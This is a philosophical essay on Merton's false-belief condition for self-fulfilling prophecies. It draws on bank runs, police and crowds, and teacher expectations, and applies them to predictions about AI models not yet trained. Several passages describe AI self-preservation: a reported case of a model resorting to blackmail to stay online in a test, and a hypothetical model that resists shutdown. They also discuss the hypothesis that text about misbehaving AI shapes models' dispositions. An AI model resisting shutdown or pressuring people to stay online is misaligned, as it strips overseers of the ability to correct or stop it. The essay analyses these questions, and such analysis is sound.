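# Merton's false-belief condition and predictions about AI systems not yet trained

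## Merton's definition and the problem of a model that does not exist yet

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a belief or prediction that comes true because of what people do in response to it. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton named the idea in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) and required that the belief be false when people first hold it. People who use the phrase today often leave out this condition. It makes sense for beliefs about things that already exist, such as a bank or a group of workers, but fits much less well when the belief is about an artificial intelligence system that nobody has built. Someone who says that a laboratory's next model will misbehave may have nothing to be wrong about yet, because the model does not exist. The prediction can still help to shape the model, since language models learn from what people write and the people who train them read forecasts.

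### The definition and the comet

Merton built on the sociologist W. I. Thomas's observation that people act on what they take a situation to be, and that the consequences are real even when they have misread it. A self-fulfilling prophecy is a special case in which "a false definition of the situation" leads to "a new behavior which makes the originally false conception come true". His best-known example is a run on a sound bank. But Brandmayr (2023), in *The Political Flexibility of the Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, points out that most of Merton's essay, written for general readers, is about race relations in the United States.

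Merton's main example is the trade union. White union members believed that Black workers were strikebreakers by nature and kept them out. After the First World War, thousands of Black workers who were out of a job and shut out of the unions took work from employers whose staff were on strike. White unionists could then see their opinion confirmed. Merton called this outcome a "reign of error", because the prophet will cite the course of events as proof that he was right from the beginning.

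Merton thought that predictions affect their own outcomes only in human affairs. Predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit, but a rumour about a bank helps determine the bank's future.

Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, argues that this puts the line in the wrong place. Suppose a physicist correctly works out that an asteroid will hit the Earth in a hundred days and that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer believes the forecast and invents something that can. The forecast was a physical prediction about a rock, and it still changed what happened. Predictions don't affect the comet because nobody both wants to move it and is able to. That seems right, and a model in development is very different from the comet in this respect, because people choose nearly everything that goes into it.

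### Why the belief had to be false

The word "false" in the definition separates beliefs that bring about their own confirmation from beliefs that were accurate to begin with. A teacher might believe that a student has great ability, and the student might then do very well. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, gives two explanations that fit these facts equally well. The student may have been gifted, and the teacher noticed. Or the teacher's belief may have led to harder material and warmer encouragement, which produced the results. An onlooker would see the belief confirmed in either case, but only in the second would a different belief have led to a different result.

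Biggs adds that the people involved must think the facts led to their belief, when in fact their belief brought about the facts. British drivers keep to the left because they expect other drivers to, but they know that this is the reason, so he does not count the practice as a self-fulfilling prophecy. The teacher's mistake is understandable, since many beliefs do simply follow the facts.

Whether the belief was false at the start determines which story is true. If Black workers were no more inclined than anyone else to break strikes before the unions excluded them, then the unionist was wrong at that time, regardless of who broke strikes later. Merton's evidence is that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from the industries where unions had begun to admit Black workers. This is evidence about what happens when people stop acting on the belief, and Merton infers from it that the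 belief had been false. The inference is a short step when the workers already exist, but it connects two different claims. One is about how things stood at the start, and the other is about the counterfactual baseline, meaning what would have happened had nobody made or used the prediction.

Even when a prediction concerns something that already exists, it can bring about its own truth without having been false to begin with. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, describe a student whose teacher expected her to succeed and so gave her demanding exercises. The exercises led to her success, but without them she would have found some other source of motivation and succeeded anyway. The prediction still caused her success, much as a careless bonfire causes a forest fire even if lightning would soon have started a similar one. King and Mertens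 therefore drop the false-belief condition and require only that the outcome came about through the way somebody used the prediction. They keep Merton's worry that a prediction that comes true gives no error signal, so any flaws in the reasoning behind it stay hidden.

Merton's definition is also awkward to apply to beliefs about the future. A "definition of the situation" sounds like a belief about the present, but two of the shorter examples in his 1948 essay are predictions. An anxious student is convinced that he will fail, worries instead of studying, and fails. Two governments think war inevitable, arm against each other, and go to war. Merton calls the student's anxiety "initially fallacious". Presumably the student's error was to think that he was bound to fail, when a calmer student with the same abilities would have passed. The prediction that he would fail can hardly have been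 the error, since he did fail.

Others soon extended the term in the same way. Brandmayr describes how Lewis Killian, a sociologist working for the Attorney General of Florida in the 1950s, surveyed police officers about school desegregation. Many expected riots that they could not control. Killian warned that these expectations might become self-fulfilling prophecies, because officers who think they cannot keep order will not try very hard to. Whether the riots would happen was still undecided. In 1971, President Nixon said he was counting on his optimistic economic forecast to become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Merton's recorded objection was that such a prophet first needs credibility, not that the forecast had to be false.

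### What exists before a model does

A language model is a program that produces text. Its behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers, called weights, which are set by training rather than by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, describes the usual order of events. Developers first collect and clean a dataset, much of it from the internet. During pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little whenever it gets something wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but has not yet been adapted to a particular use. Post-training then shapes how the model answers and acts. Developers may show it examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which they reward some outputs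 and penalise others. They typically alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

The model's dispositions result from all this. A disposition is what a system would tend to do in given circumstances, whether or not those circumstances arise. A wine glass is fragile before anyone drops it. Similarly, a model could be disposed to resist shutdown even if nobody ever tries to shut it down.

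It is unsettled which stage of training matters most for a model's dispositions. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Pretraining* that a base model already has what they call an alignment prior, a spread of good and bad behaviours from which it draws when asked to play a particular character, such as an AI assistant. They reject the common assumption that pretraining produces neutral material for post-training to shape. If they are right, a model acquires some of its dispositions from the pretraining text, before anyone rewards or penalises its behaviour.

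Before training starts there are no weights, so nothing exists that could have a disposition. There is only a plan, a dataset or the material for one, and a group of developers with intentions and worries. For example, Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the AI company OpenAI was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning after a security test had reached another company's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company wanted to do smaller-scale training first, to see how models behaved and to gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that the models act as their developers intend. Because reinforcement learning is a late stage of training, an earlier version of the model may well have existed, but the version that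 the large run would produce did not yet exist. OpenAI could only examine smaller, related models and reason from them.

### Three readings of one sentence

Suppose someone says during such a delay, "The next model will resist shutdown." Resisting shutdown means taking steps to avoid being switched off. Anthropic, another AI company, reported roughly this behavior in 2025, when its Opus 4 model resorted to blackmail to stay online in a fictional test scenario. The prediction could mean at least three things, and the false-belief condition applies differently to each.

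On the *particular* reading, the sentence means that one future model, the next one the company trains, will resist. This reading makes it clearest whether the prophecy comes true, but hardest to say what could make the sentence false today. There are no weights to inspect, and "the next model" does not yet refer to anything, just as "the next president" does not before an election. If the plan, the data and the developers' habits determine how the model will turn out, the sentence is already true or false, though nobody can check which. If they don't, it is unclear whether the sentence is true, false or neither.

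On the *tendency* reading, the speaker means that training of this kind tends to produce models that resist shutdown. That claim can be false today, and a critic can already dispute it with evidence from existing models and small training runs. But the next model could resist even if the claim is false, or behave perfectly even if it is true. Showing that the tendency claim was false in March and that the particular model resisted in October therefore does not show that the same belief went from false to true.

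The prediction can also be read as a *conditional*: if the developers train on this dataset with these rewards, the resulting model will resist. This can be true even if nobody ever carries out the plan. If the developers believe it and change the rewards out of fear, the conditional is as true as it was before, because they have only prevented its "if" part from happening. Now suppose the prediction itself is included in the dataset. The developers are then training on a slightly different dataset, so a different conditional applies. Training on the old data might have produced a docile model and training on the new data a resistant one, without any conditional changing from false to true.

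King and Mertens allow for predictions about matters that are "determined but unverified" as well as matters not yet determined. They can include both because they drop the false-belief condition. For anyone who keeps the condition, whether it can apply depends on which kind of matter the prediction is taken to be about. People who make such predictions seldom say which they mean.

### How the prediction could reach the model

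A prediction about a future model has two routes by which it can affect that model.

A prediction about AI could help fulfil itself through training data. Once published, it can end up in a dataset along with stories and articles on the same theme, and a model trained on them learns what an AI is supposed to be like. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that text describing misbehaving AI makes the models trained on it misbehave more. Tice and colleagues have tested it by pretraining small models on varying amounts of such text. Anthropic similarly thinks that its own model's blackmail came mainly from internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). This is a developer's explanation after the event, and it deserves only as much confidence as the experiments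 support.

The text route does not fit easily with any definition so far. A science fiction writer does not believe the story, and the developers who collect it as training data may never have read it. Biggs's sequence starts with somebody who believes something and acts on the belief. Harel also requires an agent who reacts to a belief. He allows that advanced AI systems could in principle be such agents, but thinks that for now only humans are known to be. He recalls an exchange from half a century ago in which the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum imagined a computer that predicts a missile will miss, and whose prediction, passed on as new instructions, makes the missile hit. Roger Buck replied that the missile follows orders and believes nothing. One could say the same of a model whose weights are adjusted to fit a sentence. King and Mertens require less. They let an automated process count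 as using a prediction, provided it treats the prediction as information to rely on. A training program that treats the sentence as a string of words to be predicted, just as it would treat a recipe, does not obviously do that.

The other route is through the developers' decisions, where belief plays its usual role. The developers believe the prediction and change the data, rewards, tests or schedule in response. The prediction need not be published; a private memo would be enough. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) illustrates the sort of response to expect. When a model in limited internal use failed in ways that the company's tests had not caught, OpenAI paused access, built new tests, worked on the model's alignment and added monitoring. OpenAI was responding to failures that had already happened, but a forecast that its staff believed could prompt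 the same work.

Decisions of this kind would mostly push the outcome away from the prediction. Merton called a prediction that changes behaviour so that it fails to come true a "suicidal prophecy", and he set it aside in a footnote. But developers convinced that every capable model resists shutdown might also make resistance more likely, by working on stronger external controls and neglecting the model's disposition to resist. The same prediction could therefore make resistance more likely through the training text and less likely through developers' decisions, and its net effect is unknown until someone studies it.

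Suppose the next model resists shutdown, and the person who predicted it claims to have been right from the beginning. Merton's answer was that the belief was false when the person first held it. Does that answer work when the belief is about a model that did not exist yet? The prediction may have been true, false or neither when it was made. If it was neither, how could anyone distinguish a prophecy that made itself true from one that was true all along?

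## The solvent bank: a false belief about the present

Merton's answer works best when the belief can be checked against something. His essay opens with a bank, which has a balance sheet listing what it owns and owes. Merton invented the bank, so he could decide what the balance sheet contained.

### Black Wednesday

It is 1932, and the Last National Bank is flourishing. It can quickly turn much of what it owns into cash. One Wednesday its president, Cartwright Millingville, arrives at work and sees two dozen men from the local steel plant and mattress factory queuing in front of the tellers. They are normally paid on Saturday, so he hopes they haven't lost their jobs. Soon the usual hum of business turns into a din. People have heard that the bank is insolvent, meaning that it owes more than it owns, and they want their money out while there is still some left. The queue frightens other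 depositors, who join it, and by the end of Thursday the bank has failed.

Merton adds in brackets that "we know" the bank was solvent and would have survived for many years without the rumour. Readers know this only because he says so. In a parable he can stipulate the state of the bank's accounts on Wednesday morning and what would have happened without the rumour, but in a real bank failure someone would have to find out both.

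### "Is insolvent" and "will fail"

Merton also conflates two claims. The rumour is that the bank *is insolvent*, but he then calls it a "prophecy of collapse", which is a claim that the bank *will fail*. Biggs does the same in his step-by-step account of the run, where one depositor believes that the bank is insolvent and withdraws, which leads another to believe it and withdraw, and so on until the bank fails. The depositors start with a belief about the bank's accounts, but the outcome is that the bank closes.

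"The bank is insolvent", said on Wednesday morning, is a claim about what the bank owns and owes then. An accountant could check it and would find it false. Strictly speaking, that claim never becomes true. Someone who says the same words on Thursday night may well be right, but they are talking about Thursday night. Merton's phrase about a false conception coming true makes sense if the conception is a general picture of the bank that people hold from one day to the next. With that small allowance, the bank example easily fits the false-belief condition.

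"The bank will fail" is much harder to call false than "The bank is insolvent". Suppose two customers bet on Wednesday morning about whether the bank will fail that week, and it fails by Friday. The one who bet against failure can't refuse to pay on the ground that the prediction was false when they made the bet. Calling it false requires either a theory on which statements about an undecided future are not yet true, which philosophers dispute, or a stronger reading of "will fail", such as "is bound to fail, whatever the depositors think" or "would fail even without the rumour". Both of these stronger claims are false on Wednesday morning in Merton's example, but the winner predicted only that the bank would fail.

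This hardly matters for the Last National, because its depositors also had a false belief about the present, and that belief led them to withdraw their money. It would matter if depositors could ruin a sound bank without believing anything false about it.

### A hundred depositors

In *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, the economists Diamond and Dybvig (1983) used a mathematical model to show how a bank can collapse even when its investments carry no risk. Diamond (2007) later explained the model with simple numbers in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*.

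A hundred depositors each put 1 into the bank. The bank invests the money, and each unit is worth 2 if the bank holds it to the end but only 1 if it sells early. Twenty-five of the depositors will need their money early and the other 75 will be able to wait, but nobody knows who will be who when they deposit. The bank therefore offers a kind of insurance by paying 1.28 to anyone who withdraws early, which is more than they would have got by owning the investment themselves. In return, those who wait accept somewhat less than 2.

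If only the 25 who need money come early, the bank pays them 25 × 1.28 = 32. The remaining 68 doubles to 136, and the 75 patient depositors get about 1.81 each. Since 1.81 is more than 1.28, they were right to wait.

If all 100 come early, the bank owes them 128 and can raise only 100. It pays the first 78 people in the queue in full, which takes 99.84. The 79th gets the remaining 0.16 and the last 21 get nothing. A depositor who stayed at home would also get nothing, so anyone who expects everybody else to run should run too.

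Between these extremes there is a point at which running becomes the better choice. Let *f* be the share of depositors whom someone expects to withdraw early. Paying them uses up 1.28*f* of every unit deposited. What remains doubles, and the bank divides it among the share 1 − *f* who waited. Each of them therefore gets

2(1 − 1.28*f*) / (1 − *f*)

Running is better when this comes to less than 1.28. Multiplying out gives 2 − 2.56*f* < 1.28 − 1.28*f*, so *f* > 0.72/1.28 = 0.5625, or about 56%. With 56 early withdrawals, the people who wait still get just under 1.29 each. With 57, they get about 1.26 and would have done better to withdraw early. Since 25 people will withdraw in any case, running becomes sensible once people expect just 32 of the other 75 to run.

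Nobody in this calculation has to be wrong about the bank. A depositor can know exactly what its investments are worth and still run because she expects the others to. Diamond gives the example of a newspaper story that the bank is doing badly. People who know the story is inaccurate may withdraw anyway because they think others will act on it, and if the others do, that belief was true. Diamond and Dybvig suggest that events that aren't about the bank's condition could also trigger a run, such as a run at another bank or even sunspots, as long as everyone sees them and expects everyone else to react.

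Biggs reaches a similar conclusion without the mathematics. A depositor loses little by withdrawing from a sound bank, but she may lose all the money she leaves in an unsound one. Withdrawing can therefore be rational even if there is only a small chance that the rumour is true. She believes only that the bank might be insolvent, which may be reasonable given what she has heard.

Diamond calls both outcomes in this example self-fulfilling prophecies. If everyone expects 25 withdrawals there will be 25, and if everyone expects 100 there will be 100 (each forecast is a fixed point, one that is still accurate after people have reacted to it). Merton says that the Last National's stability had depended on its depositors' belief that it would keep its promises. That belief helped to make itself true for years but, oddly, Merton's definition excludes it because it wasn't false.

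### How much the balance sheet settles

In Diamond's example, the value of the bank's investments is already settled at 100 now, or 200 if the bank can wait. But that value doesn't decide whether the bank will survive, which depends on what depositors expect of each other. So even in Merton's own case, the bank's survival was still open on Wednesday morning.

The size of this part depends on the bank. *Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) reviews the evidence on why banks fail and uses a simple model in which loan quality can vary. In the model, a bank closes if withdrawals exceed its cash, and closing destroys some of the value of its loans, since an outsider may be worse at collecting them than the banker. For example, a bank might have 20 in cash and loans with a face value of 80, owe its depositors 84, and lose a fifth of whatever its loans are worth if it closes.

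| What the loans will repay, per 1.00 lent | Is the bank insolvent on Wednesday? | Will it fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.80 | Yes | Yes, with or without a rumour |
| From 0.80 up to 1.00 | No | Only if enough depositors run |
| 1.00 or more | No | No, since depositors have no reason to run |

In the top row, "The bank will fail" is true all along, and a run only affects the date. In the bottom row, it is false throughout. This is a problem for applying Merton's condition to the prediction itself. If the facts on Wednesday already make the prediction false, the bank won't fail, and the prophecy cannot fulfil itself. The prediction can make itself true only in the middle row, where the bank's accounts don't determine whether it will fail.

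Some economists think that the outcome in the middle row is less open than it looks. Suppose each depositor has a slightly inaccurate private impression of how good the loans are. Models of this kind, which Correia and colleagues also describe, have a single cut-off somewhere in the middle range, say 0.90. Everyone withdraws if the loans are worth less than this, and the bank survives if they are worth more. A bank at 0.85 is solvent and would survive if nobody ran, but depositors will run. So on Wednesday morning "The bank is insolvent" is false, but "The bank will fail" is already true. The depositors' expectations still cause the failure, but the quality of the loans determines those expectations.

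### Were the real rumours false?

Biggs identifies the Chicago banking panic of June 1932 as the setting of Merton's parable. The economic historians Charles Calomiris and Joseph Mason found that the Chicago banks that failed had been weaker beforehand than those that survived. Depositors ran on solvent and insolvent banks alike, but Calomiris and Mason concluded that the runs had not caused solvent banks to fail.

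One could object that Chicago is a single episode and that other cases looked more like the parable. Milton Friedman called the Bank of the United States, which failed in December 1930, a "perfectly good bank" brought down by a run. Later scholars pointed to its heavy property lending in a falling market and to fraud that hid its losses. Examiners had known about these problems well before the bank failed.

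Correia and colleagues estimate how often a run brought down a solvent bank in the years before federal deposit insurance. Receivers, the officials who wind up failed banks, collected enough from the assets to cover an average of 75% of what the banks owed, which suggests that most of the banks had been insolvent. But closing a bank may itself reduce what its assets are worth, and nobody can observe by how much. The share of failures that involved a run on a solvent bank is 8% if closure destroyed no value, and 22% if it destroyed 20% of the bank's value. So even though the belief was about the present and was definitely true or false, the bank's failure damaged the evidence that would show which.

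*Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of the parable. The researchers used language models to search old newspapers and found 3,984 runs on American banks between 1863 and 1934. Among the weakest tenth of banks, 59% of those that suffered a run failed, but runs seldom brought down banks in the strongest tenth. The researchers also identified 53 runs that, according to the newspapers, came from misinformation or confusion and had nothing to do with the condition of the bank or the economy. Only 11% of these, about six, ended in failure, and those banks were weak or fraudulent. Strong banks survived by getting more money from their owners, borrowing from other banks, or closing temporarily while someone examined the books, which Millingville apparently didn't consider.

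False rumours seem to have rarely killed healthy banks, though six banks is a small number and the Depression may have been worse than other periods in this respect. Someone who knew only that a bank had failed after a run should usually have guessed that it was in trouble before the run. Merton's story could happen, but most failures are better explained by people thinking the bank was unsound because it was.

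### Taking the belief away

Merton also tested whether a belief had been false by looking at what happened once people could no longer act on it, or had no reason to. He does this in a sequel to the bank story. Around 635 American banks a year suspended operations in the 1920s, and 2,276 a year in the four years around the crash of 1929. In the twelve years after the government set up federal deposit insurance and passed other banking laws, the average was 28 a year.

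Diamond's example explains why insurance could have this effect. If the government guarantees 1.81 to everyone who waits, patient depositors have no reason to care how many others withdraw, even though the investments haven't changed. But the drop from 2,276 to 28 doesn't show that the earlier rumours were false. Congress changed other rules at the same time, the economy recovered, and roughly 9,000 banks, many of them weak, had already closed.

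His test works better on the trade unions. Black workers admitted to the unions had more jobs to choose from and no longer needed the ones employers offered during strikes. Strikebreaking by Black workers largely ended in the industries where unions admitted them.

This is good evidence because the unionists believed that these workers were strikebreakers by nature. That is a claim about a disposition, so it also covers workers whom the unions let in, and letting them in tests it. As with the bank, the claim about the present was false, but the prediction that these workers would break strikes came true, since many of them did so after the war.

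The test has its own weak points. Merton gives no figures, and unions may have opened up first in industries that had seen little strikebreaking. The workers they admitted in the 1930s and 1940s were also often not the people they had excluded in 1919, so we have to assume that the earlier workers would have behaved in much the same way. That seems a fair assumption, since the unionists' claim was about the nature of the whole group and was not limited to one decade.

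### The test sentence

"The next model will resist shutdown" is a prediction, like "The bank will fail". But an untrained model has no equivalent of the bank's balance sheet, or of existing workers whose behaviour might show what they were like all along. The nearest present facts are the training plan and the data, and people can be wrong about those. Someone might believe that the dataset is full of stories about machines that refuse to be switched off when it contains hardly any. Merton's condition fits that belief as well as it fits the rumour about the Last National.

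It doesn't follow that the prediction is false. It would be false now if the plan and data already ruled out resistance, but then it could come true only if somebody changed them. Nobody can yet draw up a table for training plans like the one for the bank, showing the point at which a model will resist whatever people predict and the point at which it never will. Until someone can, the parable gives no reason to call the test sentence false on the day someone says it.

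## The crowd and the police: beliefs with no earlier fact to match

A crowd has no equivalent of a bank's books, which somebody could check even if nobody does so in time. Biggs, citing the social psychologists Stott and Reicher (1998), considers a case in which police attack an unruly crowd indiscriminately and the crowd fights back. If the police attacked because they believed the crowd was violent, the fighting seems to them to confirm that belief. Merton would answer that the crowd was peaceable until the police charged, but Biggs asks whether it makes sense to think of such a crowd as peaceable by nature.

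### What was the crowd like before?

Some facts about the crowd are easy to establish, such as whether people were shouting or had thrown anything. But an officer who calls a crowd violent is usually describing what it is inclined to do. This crowd may have been inclined both to fight if attacked and to go home if left alone, in which case "violent" and "peaceable" would each be only half of the description.

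A defender of Merton's condition can therefore ask exactly what the officers believed. If they thought the crowd would attack people whatever the police did, they were wrong, and the case fits his definition. If they thought it would fight when charged, they were right from the start. If they thought only that there would be violence that afternoon, whether they were right depended partly on an order nobody had given yet. Officers probably don't distinguish between these beliefs before a charge.

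This defence works for many cases, perhaps more than Biggs allows, but it assumes that the crowd already had a settled way of reacting. A crowd may consist of several hundred people who arrived separately, only a few of them looking for a fight. Until the police hit all of them alike, they might have little in common, and "the crowd" may not be the sort of thing that has a character.

Biggs credits Miller (1961) and Krishna (1971) with the general objection that Merton's condition causes trouble wherever it is hard to conceive of what someone was like before dealing with the person who holds the belief. King and Mertens also cite Krishna as a critic of the demand that a false claim become true. Biggs calls the difficulty epistemological, meaning that it concerns what anyone can know, but it also seems to concern whether there was any fact to know. The officers' belief would still have been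 true or false if the crowd had a character that nobody could observe, like a rumour about a bank whose records later burned, but if the crowd had no character yet, there was no fact for the belief to match.

### Biggs's repair

Biggs's solution is to define the sequence of events without mentioning what the crowd was like at the start. Applied to this case, it goes:

1. The police believe that the crowd is violent.
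2. They therefore attack it.
3. Because they attacked it, the crowd becomes violent.

The third step must actually happen. If the police mistake an ordinary scuffle for a riot because they expected one, Biggs treats this as confirmation bias and doesn't count it.

Biggs then says that if the police had believed something else and shown restraint, the crowd would have dispersed without violence. So he describes the beliefs in self-fulfilling prophecies as "false or arbitrary", and calls a belief arbitrary if a different belief would have created a different reality. The word is slightly misleading, because people ordinarily call a belief arbitrary when someone holds it for no good reason. The police might have had excellent reasons, such as trouble at the last three marches. Their belief would still be arbitrary in Biggs's sense if the opposite belief would have led to a peaceful outcome.

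The belief also has to cause people to act as they do. Biggs doubts that one of Merton's own examples meets this condition. Merton thought that white Americans gave Black Americans inferior schooling because they believed them to be less intelligent, and that the poor schooling then produced poor results. Biggs suspects that the belief was more of an excuse for hatred and fear. He proposes imagining that the belief was different and everything else was the same. If whites who thought Black children equally intelligent still wouldn't have paid for equal schools, the case is not a self-fulfilling prophecy. Similarly, a police chief who had already decided to clear the square by noon may call the crowd violent, but that belief isn't why he clears it.

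Biggs's other requirement, which ruled out British drivers, is that the people involved mistake the causal order. Here the officers think the crowd fought because it was violent to begin with. Only one side has to make this mistake, and the people in the crowd may understand why they fought.

The repair is weakest in its claim about what would have happened. If the crowd had no settled character, it is not obvious what makes it true that it *would* have dispersed, and perhaps it only might have. Biggs avoids asking what the crowd was like by asking what it would have done, but answering the second question seems to require at least part of an answer to the first. The best evidence would come from comparing many similar crowds that the police treated differently. That could show that restraint tends to keep crowds calm, but it would leave some doubt about this one.

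Researchers have made this kind of comparison with schoolchildren. King and Mertens describe an experiment, published in 1968, in which Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson gave all the children in an elementary school an intelligence test and passed it off as one that could predict who was about to "bloom". They picked about 20% of the children at random and told the teachers that these children would make remarkable gains over the next eight months. When the children took the same test again, the named children had gained more than the others across the school as a whole.

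Some of the named children may have been about to bloom anyway, so the teachers' beliefs about them may have been true. The experiment did not require anyone to identify these children. Because the names were chosen at random, the teachers' expectations had no connection with the children's abilities, and the difference in gains indicated that the expectations had an effect. King and Mertens note that later reviewers warned against overstating the size of this effect. Still, the method shows how one could establish that beliefs of some type are arbitrary without showing that any particular one was false.

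### Transformative, operative and self-securing

King and Mertens do not require the belief to be false. They classify predictions by how they come true, and they use their example of the teacher and the student to distinguish the types.

In a *transformative* prophecy, the student would have failed without the prediction. The teacher believes she will do well and gives her harder exercises, and she succeeds because of them. In an *operative* prophecy, the exercises also produce her success, but she would have succeeded anyway. A *self-securing* prophecy guarantees the success without producing it. The teacher's expectation makes him ready to mark her work generously, but her work is so good that he never needs to. King and Mertens count transformative and operative prophecies as self-fulfilling. They exclude self-securing ones because the prediction did nothing to bring about the grade.

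Biggs's version of the crowd example is transformative, because police restraint would have prevented the fight. Now suppose that forty people near the front had brought bottles and planned to start throwing them at three o'clock, but the police charged at two and the crowd fought back. The police prediction caused this fight, but there would have been one anyway, so the prediction was operative. Finally, suppose that the commander had told his officers to record any scuffle as a riot, but the people with bottles began a real riot before anyone could follow the instruction. His prediction of a riot was then self-securing.

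Biggs's test can admit a prophecy that King and Mertens call operative, because his comparison is different from theirs. King and Mertens ask what would have happened if nobody had made and used the prediction. Biggs asks what would have happened if the teacher had believed something different, for example that the student was mediocre. A student might do well when left alone and badly under a teacher who thinks little of her and sets her dull work. The prediction of her success would then be operative for King and Mertens, and the teacher's belief would be arbitrary for Biggs. Rosenthal and Jacobson's experiment can't settle what low expectations would have done, because the researchers chose not to lower anyone's expectations, to avoid harming the children.

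This makes "Would it have happened anyway?" an incomplete question. For the crowd, the alternative to a charge could be a police force that has no opinion of the crowd and sends the usual number of officers, or one so sure the crowd is good-natured that it sends nobody. These alternatives might lead to quite different outcomes.

### What was wrong with Merton's prophets

Merton could say that the prophet was mistaken. If a self-fulfilling prophecy doesn't have to start out false, it is less clear what anyone did wrong, since they only made a prediction that came true.

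King and Mertens answer that the typical mistake is about how the prediction relates to the thing it predicts. They call it a process mistake, which means treating something as if your actions can't influence it when they can. The teachers treated a child's progress as something a test could detect, when it depended partly on them. The police treat the crowd's violence as something that will happen whatever they do. People can make this mistake whether their prediction was false, arbitrary or true from the beginning. The officers who charge at two o'clock make it even though the crowd would have started throwing bottles at three anyway.

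A mistake is also harder to notice when the prediction comes true. King and Mertens imagine police captains in one city who receive daily computer forecasts of where crime will be high. A bug in a software update makes the forecasts essentially random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted areas. They make more arrests and file more reports there, so she has no reason to doubt the forecasts. A second captain uses the forecasts only to share out the hard patrols fairly, without changing how many officers go where. She soon notices that the predicted areas have no more crime than the others. A third captain keeps her officers away from the predicted areas to spare them stress. Little crime gets recorded there, and she too notices that something is wrong.

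This thought experiment relies on a broader idea of fulfilment than Biggs's. The extra officers may record more crime without changing how people behave. King and Mertens count this as self-fulfilment if the prediction was about recorded crime. Biggs requires the people themselves to change, so for him a prediction that the area is full of criminals would be as doubtful as before.

King and Mertens also describe a self-fulfilling prophecy in which nobody misunderstands the process. Doctors predict a poor outcome for a patient in a coma and, with his interests in mind, withdraw life support. His death counts as a poor outcome, and everybody knew that withdrawing support would lead to it. If the prognosis was too gloomy, his death prevents anyone from learning this from his case. Biggs would have to exclude the example because nobody mistakes the causal order. That seems to count against his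 definition, since the error stays as well hidden as it does when people are confused.

So dropping the falsity condition keeps most of what worried Merton, but it weakens the defence of the people accused. Merton could tell a Black worker whom the unions had shut out that the accusation against him was false. Calling the accusation "arbitrary" is a weaker defence, since it means only that the worker would have acted differently if the unions had treated him differently. Where someone can show that the accusation was false, as Merton's evidence about the unions suggests it was, it is worth saying so. King and Mertens's definition allows this but doesn't require the belief to be false.

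### When either belief would be true

Philosophers had noticed beliefs of this sort long before Merton. In "The Will to Believe" (1896), William James argued that it can be reasonable to believe something before the evidence is in, partly because there are cases "where faith in a fact can help create the fact". H. H. Price took up this remark in his lecture *Self-Verifying Beliefs*, where he imagines someone crossing a small river on a narrow plank. The person will probably get across if he believes he will, and will probably fall in if he believes he will fall.

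Price calls a belief self-verifying if holding it makes it true or more likely to be true (as Harel notes, Kopec proposed a similar widening for predictions in 2011). Price adds that confidence is never enough by itself, since the walker will still fall if lightning strikes the plank or if he turns his head to look at a passing peregrine falcon. He also restricts self-verifying beliefs to the present and future, because believing something can't change the past. The police's belief in the morning that there would be fighting could help to cause fighting, but their belief in the evening that the crowd had been set on violence before arriving is about the past, so the fighting can't make it true.

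The person who holds the belief need not be the one it is about. In another of Price's examples, a headmaster thinks a boy called John could win a university scholarship. John never believes it, but the headmaster persuades him to sit the examination, and he is astonished to win. So the headmaster's belief can come true by changing what John does, even if John never shares it.

The man at the plank has two beliefs to choose from, and each would probably be true if he held it. He can't find out which to hold by inspecting the plank. The American philosopher David Velleman based a theory on this situation in "Epistemic Freedom" (1989). As Holton explains in the lecture notes *Free Will XV*, Velleman thinks that an intention is a kind of belief. To intend to do something is to believe that you will do it because you have that belief.

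Suppose a woman is wondering whether to visit her sister on Sunday. If she concludes "I will go", she will go, and if she concludes "I will stay at home", she will stay. The statements contradict each other, yet she would be right whichever one she affirmed. Velleman thinks this explains much of our sense that the future is open. Even if her past already determined what she will do, she would still be free to affirm either statement without being wrong.

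Fernandes, in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, distinguishes accounts that identify decisions with beliefs, such as Velleman's, from one that does not, and argues that the former face problems. One problem is that people often decide to do things they aren't sure they will manage. A man can firmly intend to give up smoking while doubting that he will succeed, because his last four attempts failed.

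Another objection is that, before the woman makes up her mind, she has no more evidence that she will go than that she will stay. She knows that believing either one would make it true. If she settles the matter by asking which she would prefer, she seems to have made an ordinary choice, and calling it a belief seems to add nothing. One can also question whether she could have been right either way. If her past determines that she will go, a woman who concluded that she would stay would have had a different past. Biggs has the same difficulty with his crowd, since it is hard to say what would have happened without knowing what is allowed to vary.

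These are serious problems for a theory of intention. They matter less for the simpler observation that incompatible forecasts can each be accurate if people act on them. Diamond's depositors, for example, could expect 25 withdrawals or 100 and be right either way. A police commander could be in the same position, with "They will fight" and "They will go home" each coming true if he acted on it. More information about the crowd might help him tell whether he is. If half the people there have petrol bombs, restraint is unlikely to send them home. But if either forecast would come true when he acted on it, he cannot choose between them on evidence alone and has to ask which outcome he wants.

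Biggs's police never ask this, because they think they are only finding out what the crowd is like. King and Mertens add that if everyone involved understood that a "prediction" was there only to make itself come true, it would no longer function as a prediction. It would be closer to a plan. Perhaps a commander who sees this has an intention rather than a prediction, and he might have to defend it at an inquiry.

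### Arbitrary without being false

Suppose a company's staff believe "The next model will resist shutdown", so they put their effort into external controls and leave in place rewards that happen to favour finishing a task whatever the consequences. The model then resists. If they had expected it to accept shutdown, they might have treated every sign of resistance in early versions as a fault and corrected the rewards. If so, their belief was arbitrary, but it need not have been false, because when they formed it there was no model whose dispositions they could be wrong about.

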